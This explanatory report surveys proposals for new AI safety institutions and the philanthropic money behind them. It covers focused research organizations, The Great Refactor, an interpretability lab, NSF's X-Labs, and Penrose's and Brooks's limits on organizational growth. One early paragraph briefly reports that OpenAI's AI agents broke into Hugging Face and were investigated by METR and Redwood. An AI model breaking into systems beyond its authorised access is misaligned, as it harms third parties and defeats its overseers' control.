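# Focused research organizations and megaprojects for AI safety

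## What is being proposed, and with whose money

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, either through human misuse or by pursuing aims that nobody intended. Most of this work happens inside AI companies and a few dozen fairly small outside groups. Researchers and funders have proposed adding small fixed-term nonprofits, permanent institutes, single projects costing $100 million a year or more, and a laboratory that would train its own models on the scale of the leading companies. The proposals have become more urgent because founders and staff of AI companies have pledged much of their stock to charity, and existing organizations could probably not spend that much money well.

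AI safety research includes alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend; interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings; and evaluation, which tests models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety teams with access to unreleased models that outsiders mostly lack. Nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research test models and develop safeguards, while university groups work on the more academic problems. Government institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere test models and build the state's technical expertise.

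An incident in July 2026 gives some idea of how these groups depend on one another. AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Redwood has a grant from Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that such organizations would clearly not exist without philanthropy and that government institutes have had trouble keeping staff. He called this kind of work a public good, which private firms supply too little of because many people can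 use it without paying.

### Four kinds of institution

A focused research organization, or FRO, is a nonprofit start-up with a fixed life and budget that builds one tool, dataset or method for others to use. The FRO and its funder can agree in advance on milestones, which are results the funder uses to judge whether the project should continue. The model is new, and the FROs with a track record date from 2021 or later.

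A research campus is an institute with no end date that employs its own scientists in one place. Private donors pay most of its costs. The Arc Institute, which does biology research in California, is a recent example.

People in AI safety use "megaproject" for a single project costing roughly $100 million a year or more, while the project-management literature reserves it for projects costing $1 billion or more in total. A project costing $100 million a year would have to run for ten years to reach $1 billion, so findings about billion-dollar dams and railways do not necessarily apply to AI safety megaprojects.

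A frontier-scale laboratory has the computing power, staff and budget to train models as capable as the leading companies' best. An alignment laboratory of this size would train such models to study them and make them safer. For scale, Anthropic has 5,300 employees.

| Institution | Staff | Yearly cost | Lifespan | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRO | 10 to 30 | About $3 million to $17 million ($20 million to $50 million in total) | Three to seven years | One tool, dataset or method |
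| Research campus | Typically hundreds | About $150 million at Arc | No end date | Discoveries, methods and trained scientists |
| Megaproject (AI safety sense) | Typically hundreds | $100 million or more | Until the job is done | One large result, such as a dataset or shared facility |
| Frontier-scale laboratory | Thousands at the leading companies | Billions of dollars | No end date | Frontier models and research on them |

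Only the FRO row is close to a standard specification; the other rows are order-of-magnitude estimates. Still, the differences matter for hiring and funding. An FRO needs one good leader and perhaps two or three research managers, who lead researchers day to day, set priorities, supervise, hire and end failing work. A laboratory with thousands of staff needs hundreds of research managers. A donor can give an FRO its whole budget at the start, whereas a campus or a frontier-scale laboratory has to raise money every year unless it has a large enough endowment.

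### What the field has now

Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave roughly $400 million to AI safety in 2025, according to an estimate based on 226 published grants. The estimate excludes any unpublished grants. Coefficient is expected to give about $1 billion to AI safety in 2026.

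| Funder | AI safety giving, 2025 | Expected, 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors | $60 million | $350 million | Estimate: first-half total, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Estimate from $130 million of announced grants |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | The funder's own plan |
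| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Middle of the funder's planned range |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Estimate |

These rows and a handful of smaller funders add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Both totals count some money twice, because funders also give through one another, and exclude what companies and governments spend on their own safety work.

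The $1 billion for Coefficient looks high. Berger told Smith that the organization was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes, and The Next Web reports that roughly half of this is a one-off allocation to global health charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends. That leaves about $1 billion for everything else, including farm animal welfare and scientific research. Coefficient could give $1 billion to AI safety only if it gave nothing to these other causes or exceeded its $2 billion total. Even at half the expected figure, the field's philanthropic funding would have more than doubled in a year. Some of the new grants are large enough to found an institution, such as the $160 million for a new organization called Resolution.

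### The $37 billion estimate

All of this is small beside what may follow. The most widely circulated estimate comes from the head of public goods at the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, added up three pools of stock, using the valuations of May 2026:

- The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, owns 26% of the company. At a valuation of $850 billion, the stake was worth about $220 billion.
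- Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Ransohoff assumed that they held 13% of a company worth $900 billion, and 80% of that is about $90 billion.
- Anthropic's employees can pledge shares to charity, and the company adds matching shares. An earlier estimate had put $20 billion to $40 billion in their charitable accounts when Anthropic was worth $350 billion. Scaling that range up to $900 billion gives $51 billion to $103 billion, and Ransohoff took $60 billion.

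The total is $370 billion. If the donors spend 10% of it each year, they will give $37 billion a year across all causes. Ransohoff chose 10% because foundations on average pay out 5% to 9% of their assets a year and donor-advised funds pay out 20% to 25%. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity that gives donors a tax deduction when they pay in and lets them recommend grants later. If valuations doubled and donors spent 15%, they would give $111 billion a year, which Ransohoff rounds to $100 billion. Total charitable giving in the United States is around $600 billion a year.

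To convey the scale, Ransohoff divided a round $50 billion a year by the budgets of well-regarded organizations. That sum would fund 333 Arc Institutes at about $150 million each, while the main estimate of $37 billion would fund about 247. Ransohoff concluded that spending this much would require orders of magnitude more good organizations than exist.

The payout rate is the weakest step. The OpenAI Foundation holds about 60% of the $370 billion, so a 10% payout would require it to give away $22 billion a year. It gave about $41 million in 2025. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, its board chair, Taylor (2026), announced at least $1 billion over the following year, or about half of one percent of the stake. By December 2026 the foundation had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026),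 a Chinese report drawing on the New York Times. That is fast growth for a new foundation, but if its giving stayed at $1 billion a year while the Anthropic donors spent their full 10%, the annual total would be $16 billion, not $37 billion.

### Where the two listings stand

Most of this wealth is stock, and donors can turn stock into grants on a large scale only once there is a market for it. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each on November 18, 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and its stock began trading on the Nasdaq the next day. The price swung by more than $30 over three sessions and closed at $87.64 on November 23 (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*).

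The listing changes two of Ransohoff's inputs. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) puts the founders' holdings at about 1.69 billion shares. That is roughly 10% of the company, less than Ransohoff assumed, but the company is worth much more than it was in May. The company has also contributed 5% of its shares to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which did not exist in May.

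| Pool | Ransohoff, May 2026 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $220 billion | $167 billion (end of 2025) |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | $90 billion | $118 billion (November 23) |
| Anthropic employees, with company match | $60 billion | About $70 billion (November 23) |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Not included | $74 billion (November 23) |
| Total | $370 billion | About $430 billion |

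The OpenAI figure comes from a tax filing. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) divides it into $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. The figure became public after Ransohoff's essay but describes an earlier date, so its being lower than hers isn't evidence that the stake has shrunk since May. Using Ransohoff's $220 billion instead would bring the total to about $480 billion.

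Little of the Anthropic money is available yet. Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). Many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*), and some of the founders' restrictions may last until November 2027. Shares that employees put in donor-advised funds could stay there even longer, because the law sets no minimum payout for these funds.

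OpenAI has not gone public. It filed confidentially for an offering in June 2026 without setting a date. In August, its chief financial officer told staff that it would go public in 2027 or sooner (Dina 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). Most recently, on November 4, its president, Greg Brockman, said he expected the company to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). The foundation is making grants in the meantime, but the largest pool in the estimate is still mostly shares in a private company.

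### How much of it would reach AI safety

None of the founders has a legal duty to give. Anthropic calls their pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its offering documents, and the amounts, timing and recipients are undecided. David Callahan, editor of the news site Inside Philanthropy, observed in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* that very rich people tend to give modestly early on, partly because they are busy. He still expects Anthropic's founders to follow through eventually.

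AI safety will get only part of whatever these donors give. The OpenAI Foundation divides its money among life sciences, jobs and the economy, community programmes and "AI resilience", which covers three areas, including the safety of AI models. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions large donations to traditional nonprofits and direct payments to particular populations, such as workers who lose out to AI, as possible uses of the Public Benefit Fund. It says that safety research mostly stays inside the company. Many Anthropic employees are close to effective altruism, a movement that directs donations to wherever they seem to do the most good per dollar. Its favoured causes include malaria prevention and animal welfare as well as AI safety.

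Nobody has a reliable figure for the share that would go to AI safety. If it were a tenth, $37 billion a year would bring the field $3.7 billion, about twice what philanthropic funders expect to give it in 2026. The lower total of $16 billion would bring $1.6 billion, which would still nearly double the field's budget. The case for considering new institutions therefore holds even if the $37 billion figure is much too high.

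The source of the money also creates problems. METR does not accept donations from AI companies or their executives, because its job is to examine their models, and other evaluators may face the same choice. The Next Web points out that if AI stocks fall, the budget for checking AI systems falls with them, perhaps just when the checking matters most. An FRO that already holds its whole budget could survive such a fall, but a frontier-scale laboratory that depends on yearly gifts of stock could not.

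Funders also have to find people who can use their money. Kumar Garg, whose organization Renaissance Philanthropy matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard" and not automatic. For AI safety, the difficulty comes down to whether new institutions can find staff and capable managers fast enough to be useful while AI is advancing so quickly, and which of the proposed designs have worked elsewhere in science.

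## Projects put forward for tens or hundreds of millions of dollars

By 2021, donors had pledged more to effective altruism than its charities could readily spend, so members began suggesting megaprojects that could use the surplus. Much of the money belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose Future Fund ran a public competition for project ideas in early 2022. When FTX went bankrupt that November, other donors had few detailed plans to fund, because most of the ideas were only a paragraph or two long.

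The proposals of 2025 and 2026 go further. Some have budgets and job lists, and one has led to a $1.5 billion federal programme. The usual ways of funding AI safety are poorly suited to them. Manifund (2025), a nonprofit that runs a funding platform for AI safety projects, described grants as slow, restrictive and based on what a project costs rather than what it is worth. It also complained of "funder chicken", in which each funder waits for another to commit first. This waiting causes problems for small projects and could stop a project that needs $100 million altogether.

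### The Great Refactor

In *The Great Refactor*, Bradley and Sastry propose an FRO that would use AI to translate 100 million lines of widely used open-source code into the programming language Rust before 2030. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, published the plan in August 2025 as one of 16 proposals for preparing the United States for advanced AI.

Much of the world's basic software is written in C and C++, older languages that let a program read or overwrite memory it should not access. Attackers use these errors to steal data or take over machines, and by one estimate they account for about 70% of the vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. Rust's compiler rejects most such code before it runs. Bradley and Sastry worry that AI is making the remaining flaws easier to find and exploit. Their project would therefore protect against the misuse of AI, but it would not make AI models themselves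 behave better.

Nobody does this work at scale, because the code's maintainers are often a handful of volunteers. OpenSSL, which encrypts web traffic, had five core developers in 2014, when a memory error called Heartbleed exposed at least half a million servers and cost an estimated $500 million or more to clean up. Companies fix their own code, but none has much reason to pay to rewrite a library that its competitors also use. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funds research on translating C to Rust, and Microsoft translates some of its own code, but neither effort would get the maintainers of hundreds of small libraries to switch. Bradley and Sastry considered another DARPA project and a new government team, but chose an FRO because it could hire more freely, take private money and change course as AI improved.

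| Item | Cost over five years | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 43 staff, with benefits and taxes | $69.9 million | 71% |
| Grants to maintainers | $10 million | 10% |
| Rent, insurance, legal and other overheads | $8.25 million | 8% |
| AI services | $5 million | 5% |
| Outside security testing | $5 million | 5% |
| Total | $98.15 million | |

This comes to 98 cents a line and is about twice the top of the usual range for an FRO. Bradley and Sastry first ask the US government for $100 million, but in their detailed recommendations they ask it for $50 million to $75 million and expect technology companies to cover 30% to 40% of the total.

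The largest staff group would be 15 Rust engineers, who would check the translations. Splitting 100 million lines equally over five years would require each engineer to check about 6,000 lines every working day, far more than anyone can read carefully. Bradley and Sastry plan to have software do most of the checking by comparing how the old and new code behave, with experts doing the final review. The project depends on these automatic tests, but Bradley and Sastry acknowledge that even extensive tests may not prove that two programs do the same thing.

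They estimate that the project would save $2 billion. They assume that a vulnerability costs $3,000 to fix, that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities at an average cost of $4.8 million, and that 70% of vulnerabilities are memory errors. The expected cost of one vulnerability is then $27,000, so saving $2 billion means preventing about 74,000 memory errors. The code would need to contain about 106,000 vulnerabilities of all kinds, or roughly one per thousand lines. Old, heavily tested libraries may well have fewer. At a tenth of that rate, the project would save $200 million, still twice the project's cost, if people install the new versions.

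### Has AI made the project cheaper or unnecessary?

AI has become much better at programming since August 2025. Bradley and Sastry noted then that AI wrote more than a quarter of new code at some large technology companies. Infobae reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90% of the code contributed at Anthropic in September (*Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...*). Bradley and Sastry expected general-purpose models to solve part of the problem anyway, so their proposal advised against building elaborate translation tools.

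Cheaper translation would save little of their budget. If AI services were free, the cost would fall by $5 million. Replacing all 15 Rust engineers with AI would save another $21 million over five years, leaving a total of about $72 million, or 72 cents a line. Most of the rest pays for security specialists, infrastructure, management and getting people to adopt the new code. AI may make some of these jobs quicker, but a volunteer maintainer who doesn't know Rust still has to agree to take over a library written in it.

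The project also has alternatives. Maintainers could use AI to find and patch flaws in the existing C code, which would avoid a migration but fix only the flaws that someone has found. Another option is to write new code in safer languages and leave most of the old code alone. This approach was the main reason memory errors fell from 76% to 24% of vulnerabilities in Google's Android operating system over six years. If The Great Refactor were written today, it would probably propose a smaller project, with fewer people checking translations and a larger share of the money going to maintainers.

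### An interpretability laboratory

The case for a large interpretability laboratory is older and less specific. In a 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped that researchers could understand the inner workings of AI systems before those systems reached "an overwhelming level of power". He wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* compares the field to medical imaging and argues for government action to speed it up. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a DARPA-led programme on interpretability and on ways to control AI systems and make them more robust. These sources give reasons to spend more on interpretability but don't provide a design for a laboratory.

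The salaries in The Great Refactor give a rough idea of the cost. It budgets an average of $425,000 per AI engineer, plus 40% for benefits and taxes. At that rate, a hundred researchers would cost about $60 million a year before the laboratory bought any computing power. Existing grants are much smaller. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* (2026) offered $300,000 to $1 million for projects lasting one to three years, so its largest grant would pay for fewer than two of these researchers for a year.

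Meanwhile, the companies with the best access to frontier models have become less ambitious. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team moved away from trying to explain neural networks fully and towards safety work that could pay off within 18 months. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but that translating its internal activity into text was going better. Anthropic now runs monitors on its products based on tools that do this translation, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

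Google DeepMind's team had already given lower priority to research on sparse autoencoders, a popular method for breaking a model's internal activity into simpler features that people can try to name. The team had found that these features did little to help with practical tasks. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists the team's report of the disappointing results.

A donor who endowed a hundred researchers to reverse-engineer neural networks would be going against the recent judgement of two of the strongest teams in the field. Anthropic's team changed course because the work was hard, even though it had money, skilled staff and direct access to the models. An outside laboratory would have less access and would need some reason to expect better results. These decisions could still leave a gap for a nonprofit if companies stop paying for slow, basic work that everyone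 could use, but the gap may be smaller than it looks. Goodfire's *Our Series B* describes a private company that sells interpretability tools and still invests in foundational research. The sounder plan is a laboratory that agrees early milestones with its funder, perhaps at 18 months, and puts off hiring most of its staff until it has met them.

### Datasets and evaluation

A shared dataset suits an FRO better, because the FRO can collect the data, publish them and close. *16 Concrete, Ambitious AI Project Proposals for Science and Security* (alejoacelas, 2025) lists one such plan, by Simon Grimm, for the data AI would need to detect new disease outbreaks through metagenomics, which means sequencing all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing for one known germ. No single hospital or company has much reason to collect such data for everybody else. The Institute for Progress has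 proposed federal awards for missing datasets that would pay each team $10 million to $50 million a year for seven years, or $70 million to $350 million in total.

Evaluation is harder to fit into a fixed-term project. Companies release new models every few months, and a test that is difficult today may soon be too easy to be informative. An FRO could build testing software for other evaluators to share, but an organization that tests each new model needs funding for as long as companies keep releasing them. It also needs access to models before release, which only the companies can grant, so its budget is a weaker guide to its usefulness than a dataset project's would be. At The Great Refactor's average cost per person, employing 43 evaluators would cost about $20 million a year, but that funding would not guarantee them access to unreleased models.

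### X-Labs and the government's version

Caleb Watney, co-founder of the Institute for Progress, proposed that the US government fund whole research organizations independent of universities. His proposal, which the institute published in August 2025, called for 25 "X-Labs" and four kinds of award.

| Award | What it would pay for | Amount | Existing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| X01, Excellence | An institute doing open-ended basic science | $10 million to $50 million a year for seven years | Arc Institute |
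| X02, Execution | A team building a missing dataset, tool or platform | Same | FROs |
| X03, Experimentation | An organization that funds or incubates other people's early ideas | Same | Convergent Research, which starts FROs |
| X04, Exploration | Planning and early tests for a new institution | $1 million to $3 million over two years | |

The 25 labs would cost between $250 million and $1.25 billion a year. At most 70% could renew after seven years, to keep places open for new teams.

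Watney argues that existing funders support the wrong unit of research. The standard grant from the National Institutes of Health gives one lead scientist around $600,000 a year for three to five years for a specified project. That won't pay for a team of engineers or a large dataset, and university laboratories rely on students and junior researchers who soon leave. DARPA funds bigger projects but doesn't support institutions over the long term. Government laboratories have the scale, but he considers them too bureaucratic and too narrow in what they study.

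The government has adopted part of this. The AI Action Plan recommended long-term agreements to support FROs but gave no budget. In December 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a programme called Tech Labs for full-time, independent teams that would receive money as they met milestones. It launched the programme in May 2026 as X-Labs, promising up to $1.5 billion over a decade. Two months later the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (2026) complained that American science had come to depend on "a narrow set of legacy institutions".

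NSF's programme is much smaller than Watney's. Its $1.5 billion is $150 million a year, enough to support three labs at the maximum of $50 million a year or 15 labs at $10 million. Each team begins with a trial called Phase 0, for which NSF pays up to $1.5 million. In an interview in *A New Model for Science Funding* (Ruiz, 2026), Adam Russell, who runs X-Labs, said that he wanted to bet on teams instead of projects. He said Phase 0 would last about nine months and should take the agency "from disbelief to doubt".

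The programme has also moved more slowly than planned. When it was still called Tech Labs, the American Institute of Physics reported that NSF expected to choose teams in the first half of 2026. NSF announced the first seven teams on December 7, 2026. All are working on scientific instruments, and they include one from Convergent Research and one from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their Phase 0 awards can total at most $10.5 million, less than 1% of the programme's funding. If the trials take nine months, none of these teams will get its main funding before about September 2027, roughly two years after Watney's proposal.

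None of this money is for AI safety so far. The other four topics NSF has announced are quantum systems, AI for physical systems, the functions of genetic sequences and the physical limits of computing. The agency asked for further suggestions in September 2026, so a safety topic is possible. NSF funding for it would come with conditions that a private donor need not impose. Citizens of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea cannot fill senior posts, according to R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered*. The article also found in summer 2026 that NSF had not yet written its criteria for the main awards.

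Pierre Azoulay, an economist at MIT, accepts that ordinary grants are bureaucratic and cautious, but he argued in *Science* that institutes with block funding can create their own hierarchies and patronage, whereas grants let scientists move between employers, seek money from several sources and train students. Other academic critics feared that X-Labs would take money from university research. Daniel Correa replied in the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* (2026) that the programme uses only about 2% of NSF's research budget, all of it from the directorate that runs X-Labs. The fear was understandable, since an earlier version of the idea, *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding*, proposed paying for 20 labs out of reallocated science budgets.

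New philanthropy for AI safety wouldn't take money from existing grants in this way. But Azoulay's worry about patronage applies more strongly to AI safety, because Coefficient Giving alone supplied most of the field's philanthropic money in 2025. If it also founded the field's largest institutes, researchers who disagreed with its judgement would have few other places to go.

### Can research absorb billions?

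Some people in AI safety think the money should go elsewhere. They argue that research cannot absorb billions of dollars because the field has only a few thousand people, whereas advertising, film and political campaigns already have ways to spend such sums. They add that safety research achieves little unless laws require companies to use it.

The Great Refactor would cost about $456,000 a year for each member of staff, including overheads. At that rate, $3.7 billion a year (a tenth of the $37 billion estimate) would pay for about 8,100 people. Research organizations spending that much would have to hire more people than the field now has, or spend much of the money on computing.

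But projects need different kinds of staff. Only five of The Great Refactor's 43 staff would be AI engineers, and most of the others would come from software and security, where there are far more people to choose from. An interpretability laboratory would compete with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for a small group of specialists. Donors can therefore expand infrastructure and data projects faster than research on the models themselves, although they may most want to fund that research.

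Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, thinks donors are overlooking institutions that already exist. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a July 2026 discussion with Coefficient Giving's Alexander Berger, he said that universities could absorb $100 million or even $1 billion relatively quickly. Universities have buildings, payrolls and students, but one can accept a very large gift without having the people to turn it into useful safety research, and the limits that Watney describes in university laboratories would still apply. Reich also said that rich donors want to be effective, spend their money within their lifetimes and avoid employing a large staff, but can usually manage only two of the three. That helps explain the appeal of large projects, since one grant of $100 million takes less staff time than a hundred grants of $1 million, although a single mistake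 is also far more expensive.

### Warren Weaver and the case for people first

Another objection is that even if large spending on research is justified, institutions should come later. The model for this approach is Warren Weaver, an applied mathematician who took over the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences division in 1932. Weaver believed that the tools of physics could transform biology, and for about two decades he put roughly 80% of the division's budget into a field that hardly existed at first, which he named "molecular biology" in 1938. Many of the important experiments failed or barely worked in the first five years, but he kept funding the field. His grants went mainly to scientists at existing universities, and researchers such as Max Delbrück and Salvador Luria drew younger people into the field one at a time.

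By 1965, 18 people had won Nobel Prizes for molecular biology, and 15 of them had received Rockefeller money, on average about two decades before their prizes. One view based on this record is that AI safety funders should find a few people with excellent judgement and let them build up neglected areas over many years. Funders can then create institutions once there are enough good researchers to fill them.

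The Nobel count is weaker evidence than it seems. If Weaver funded much of a small field, most of its eventual prizewinners would have received his money whether or not he chose well. He is also famous because his bet succeeded, and funders who spent 20 years on a field that failed are not held up as models. The larger difficulty for AI safety is that Anthropic's interpretability team now wants results within 18 months, far sooner than the two decades Weaver could wait.

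His example still matters when choosing which institutions to start. A laboratory that needs a hundred interpretability researchers might have to wait for a new generation of scientists, while an FRO that hires ordinary engineers for a well-understood job does not. For the laboratory, Weaver's approach would fund promising people where they are and see how many good ones emerge. Watney's X03 awards come close to this, because they would fund scouts who back researchers and ideas before most experts do.

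### Who would run them

The people who write these proposals might not be the ones who would carry them out. The Institute for Progress' *The Launch Sequence* invited a new round of proposals in January 2026, offering authors $10,000, introductions to philanthropic funders and help recruiting someone to lead the project. The Institute for Progress says that many of the first 16 proposals have made real-world progress, and X-Labs clearly has. But X-Labs had an existing agency with the staff and budget to take it up, and a proposal for a new nonprofit would have no such agency behind it.

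Bradley and Sastry's proposal for The Great Refactor, a $100 million project, shows that useful work is going undone and sets out a sensible way to do it, in enough detail for others to check the calculations. But no proposal can show that a capable director exists and would accept the job, and funding does not guarantee one either. ARIA, a British government research agency, set aside £18 million for a new AI safety organization and later cancelled it. The Great Refactor's budget allows an average of $200,000 for executives and administrators, less than half of what it allows for an AI engineer, and one of those executives would have to run the whole project.

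## Theory: why new institutions are proposed and what limits their growth

The case for The Great Refactor follows a general argument about science that is older than the current interest in AI safety. In *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine*, Rodriques and Marblestone (2020) asked the next US administration to create 16 FROs over four years for about $1 billion. According to MIT Media Lab's *Former MIT researchers advance a new model for innovation*, the idea came from MIT researchers, most of whom were trying to map the brain. They found that some projects were too big for one laboratory and not profitable enough for a company, and soon saw the same problem in other fields.

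### Why useful tools go unbuilt

University scientists build their careers on papers and grants in their own names. Someone who spends five years as one of 20 people building a microscope or a dataset gets little credit, and much of the engineering would never make a publishable paper. Convergent Research's *Get involved* adds that university laboratories find it hard to hire many engineers at industry wages. *For-Profit Micro Focused Research Organizations* (Wagen, 2023) reports Rodriques's view that academic research is limited because universities are ultimately educational institutions.

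Companies can hire engineers and have good reason to make them work together. But they need revenue, and a price high enough to satisfy investors would keep many researchers from using the tool. Watney's complaint about bureaucracy in government laboratories applies here too. DARPA usually pays teams at several existing organizations to do separate parts of a programme, so the teams still work for different employers with different priorities.

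That leaves a gap for tools and datasets that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) calls "neither profitable nor publishable". Rodriques and Marblestone proposed to fill it with full-time teams, each under one chief executive, that would not have to publish papers or make a profit. Each FRO would have a fixed end to keep it from drifting from its purpose, and the government would renew one only in exceptional cases.

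DNA sequencing shows how valuable a shared tool can be. Over two decades, the cost of reading a million base pairs fell from more than $5,000 to less than a penny, which made possible many kinds of research that nobody had planned for. *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025), by Convergent's founders, uses this example. But a government project, universities and companies brought the price down without an FRO, so the example is better evidence for funding shared tools than for building them through FROs.

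### When a company would build it anyway

The argument fails if a company would soon build the same tool and let others use it. Convergent Research advises people to use a university laboratory or a start-up if either could do the project, because FROs take a lot of work to fund and run, and there is far more venture capital than philanthropic money for science. Large companies also build some public goods. Enduring Planet, a climate finance company that interviewed a co-founder of Convergent, gives the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and came from an FRO-like team inside Google DeepMind. DeepMind later released AlphaFold's predictions for free.

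The value of an FRO therefore depends on how long the world would otherwise have waited for what it produces. Suppose a $30 million FRO finishes a tool one year before a company would have released an equivalent for free. To justify the cost, the tool must be worth at least $30 million to its users in that year. If the wait would have been ten years, the tool needs to be worth only $3 million a year.

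In AI safety, the wait for a tool may be short, because AI companies need many of the same tools for their own models and can build them quickly. A nonprofit has a better case for building one if the companies would keep theirs to themselves, or if users need it to come from someone independent, as with tests of a company's own models.

Two of the common mistakes on Convergent's list for FRO proposals resemble plans in AI safety. One is to hire 20 of the best researchers and let them all follow their own ideas in the same building, which makes no use of a coordinated team. An interpretability laboratory with a hundred independent researchers would make this mistake. The other is to attack a field's biggest problem directly when a less glamorous tool would do more to help everyone working on it, as an alignment laboratory might. Either laboratory could still be worth funding, but its supporters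 would need an argument other than the one for FROs.

Convergent's founders think that most science does not need an FRO. They estimate that all of science has perhaps 100 to 200 gaps suited to one. Filling them all at $20 million to $50 million each would cost $2 billion to $10 billion, whereas Ransohoff estimates that AI donors might give $37 billion a year. Donors who want to spend much of that on research would need larger organizations as well, and these have to grow from small ones.

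### Why new managers need existing ones

The best-known theory of how fast organizations can grow comes from the economist Edith Penrose. In *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959), she argued that the supply of experienced managers limits how fast a company can expand. *Edith Penrose* (Langlois, 2024) traces her view of the firm to watching managers make decisions at the Hercules Powder Company, an American chemicals maker where she spent the summer of 1954.

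A company can hire experienced managers, but not ones who already know how it works and have worked with its other managers. Newcomers have to learn this on the job, because nobody can write all of it down. The existing managers have to teach them while also planning the expansion and running the company's existing work. In Penrose's words, they must "at least know and approve" the company's plans. If the company expands too quickly, its managers make mistakes and have less time to train newcomers, which slows the next round of growth. This limits how fast the company can grow, but not how large it can eventually become, because managers gain spare time as newcomers learn and new tasks become routine.

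As a result, companies that grow fast in one period tend to grow slowly in the next, a pattern economists call the Penrose effect. Tan and Mahoney (2007), in *The Dynamics of Japanese Firm Growth in U.S. Industries*, described earlier evidence for the effect as supportive but "not robust". They examined 118 investments by Japanese manufacturers in American industries, comparing growth in staff over the first three years with growth over the next three. On average, the fast growers did not slow down, but they did where the parent company had sent few of its own staff from Japan or where the American market was highly uncertain. Parents with longer experience at home kept growing more easily, perhaps because they had better routines to pass on.

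An earlier study of Japanese companies, *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context* (Tan and Mahoney, 2005), found that rapid growth hurt later growth in industries with a lot of tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and cannot easily write down. These industries are closer to the situation of a research laboratory, where judging whether a project is worth continuing depends largely on tacit knowledge.

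The largest recent test, *Acquisitive and Organic Growth in Penrose's Theory* (Lucini-Paioni, Desyllas and colleagues, 2026), followed 144,705 Dutch firms from 2011 to 2019. When a firm's own hiring made it grow ten percentage points faster in one year, it grew about 4.4 points more slowly in the next, all else equal. A study of Swedish firms from 1987 to 1996 had found a slowdown of only about one point. In the Dutch data, the slowdown was about 5.4 points for young firms and 3.0 for large ones, which suggests that new institutions would find rapid growth especially hard to sustain.

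These figures do not show that managers caused the slowdown. Neither study measured how much time managers spent on newcomers, and a firm that hires many people in one year may slow down afterward because it has filled its vacancies or used up its best opportunities. Those reasons would apply less to a laboratory with a large endowment and a long list of research problems, so the Dutch figure could overstate the difficulty of expanding one.

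Buying another company brings in managers who already work together, but Lucini-Paioni and colleagues found that acquisitions slightly reduced a firm's growth outside the acquisition in the following year before increasing it two to four years later. A new safety laboratory that absorbed an existing research group would probably see a similar delay.

### Brooks's law

Even with enough managers, a larger team has to spend more time coordinating. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, gave the classic account of this in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). He pointed out that if every person on a project may need to talk to every other, a team of n people has n(n-1)/2 pairs. When a team grows from 10 people to 80, the number of pairs grows from 45 to 3,160, or about 70 times as many for a team eight times as large.

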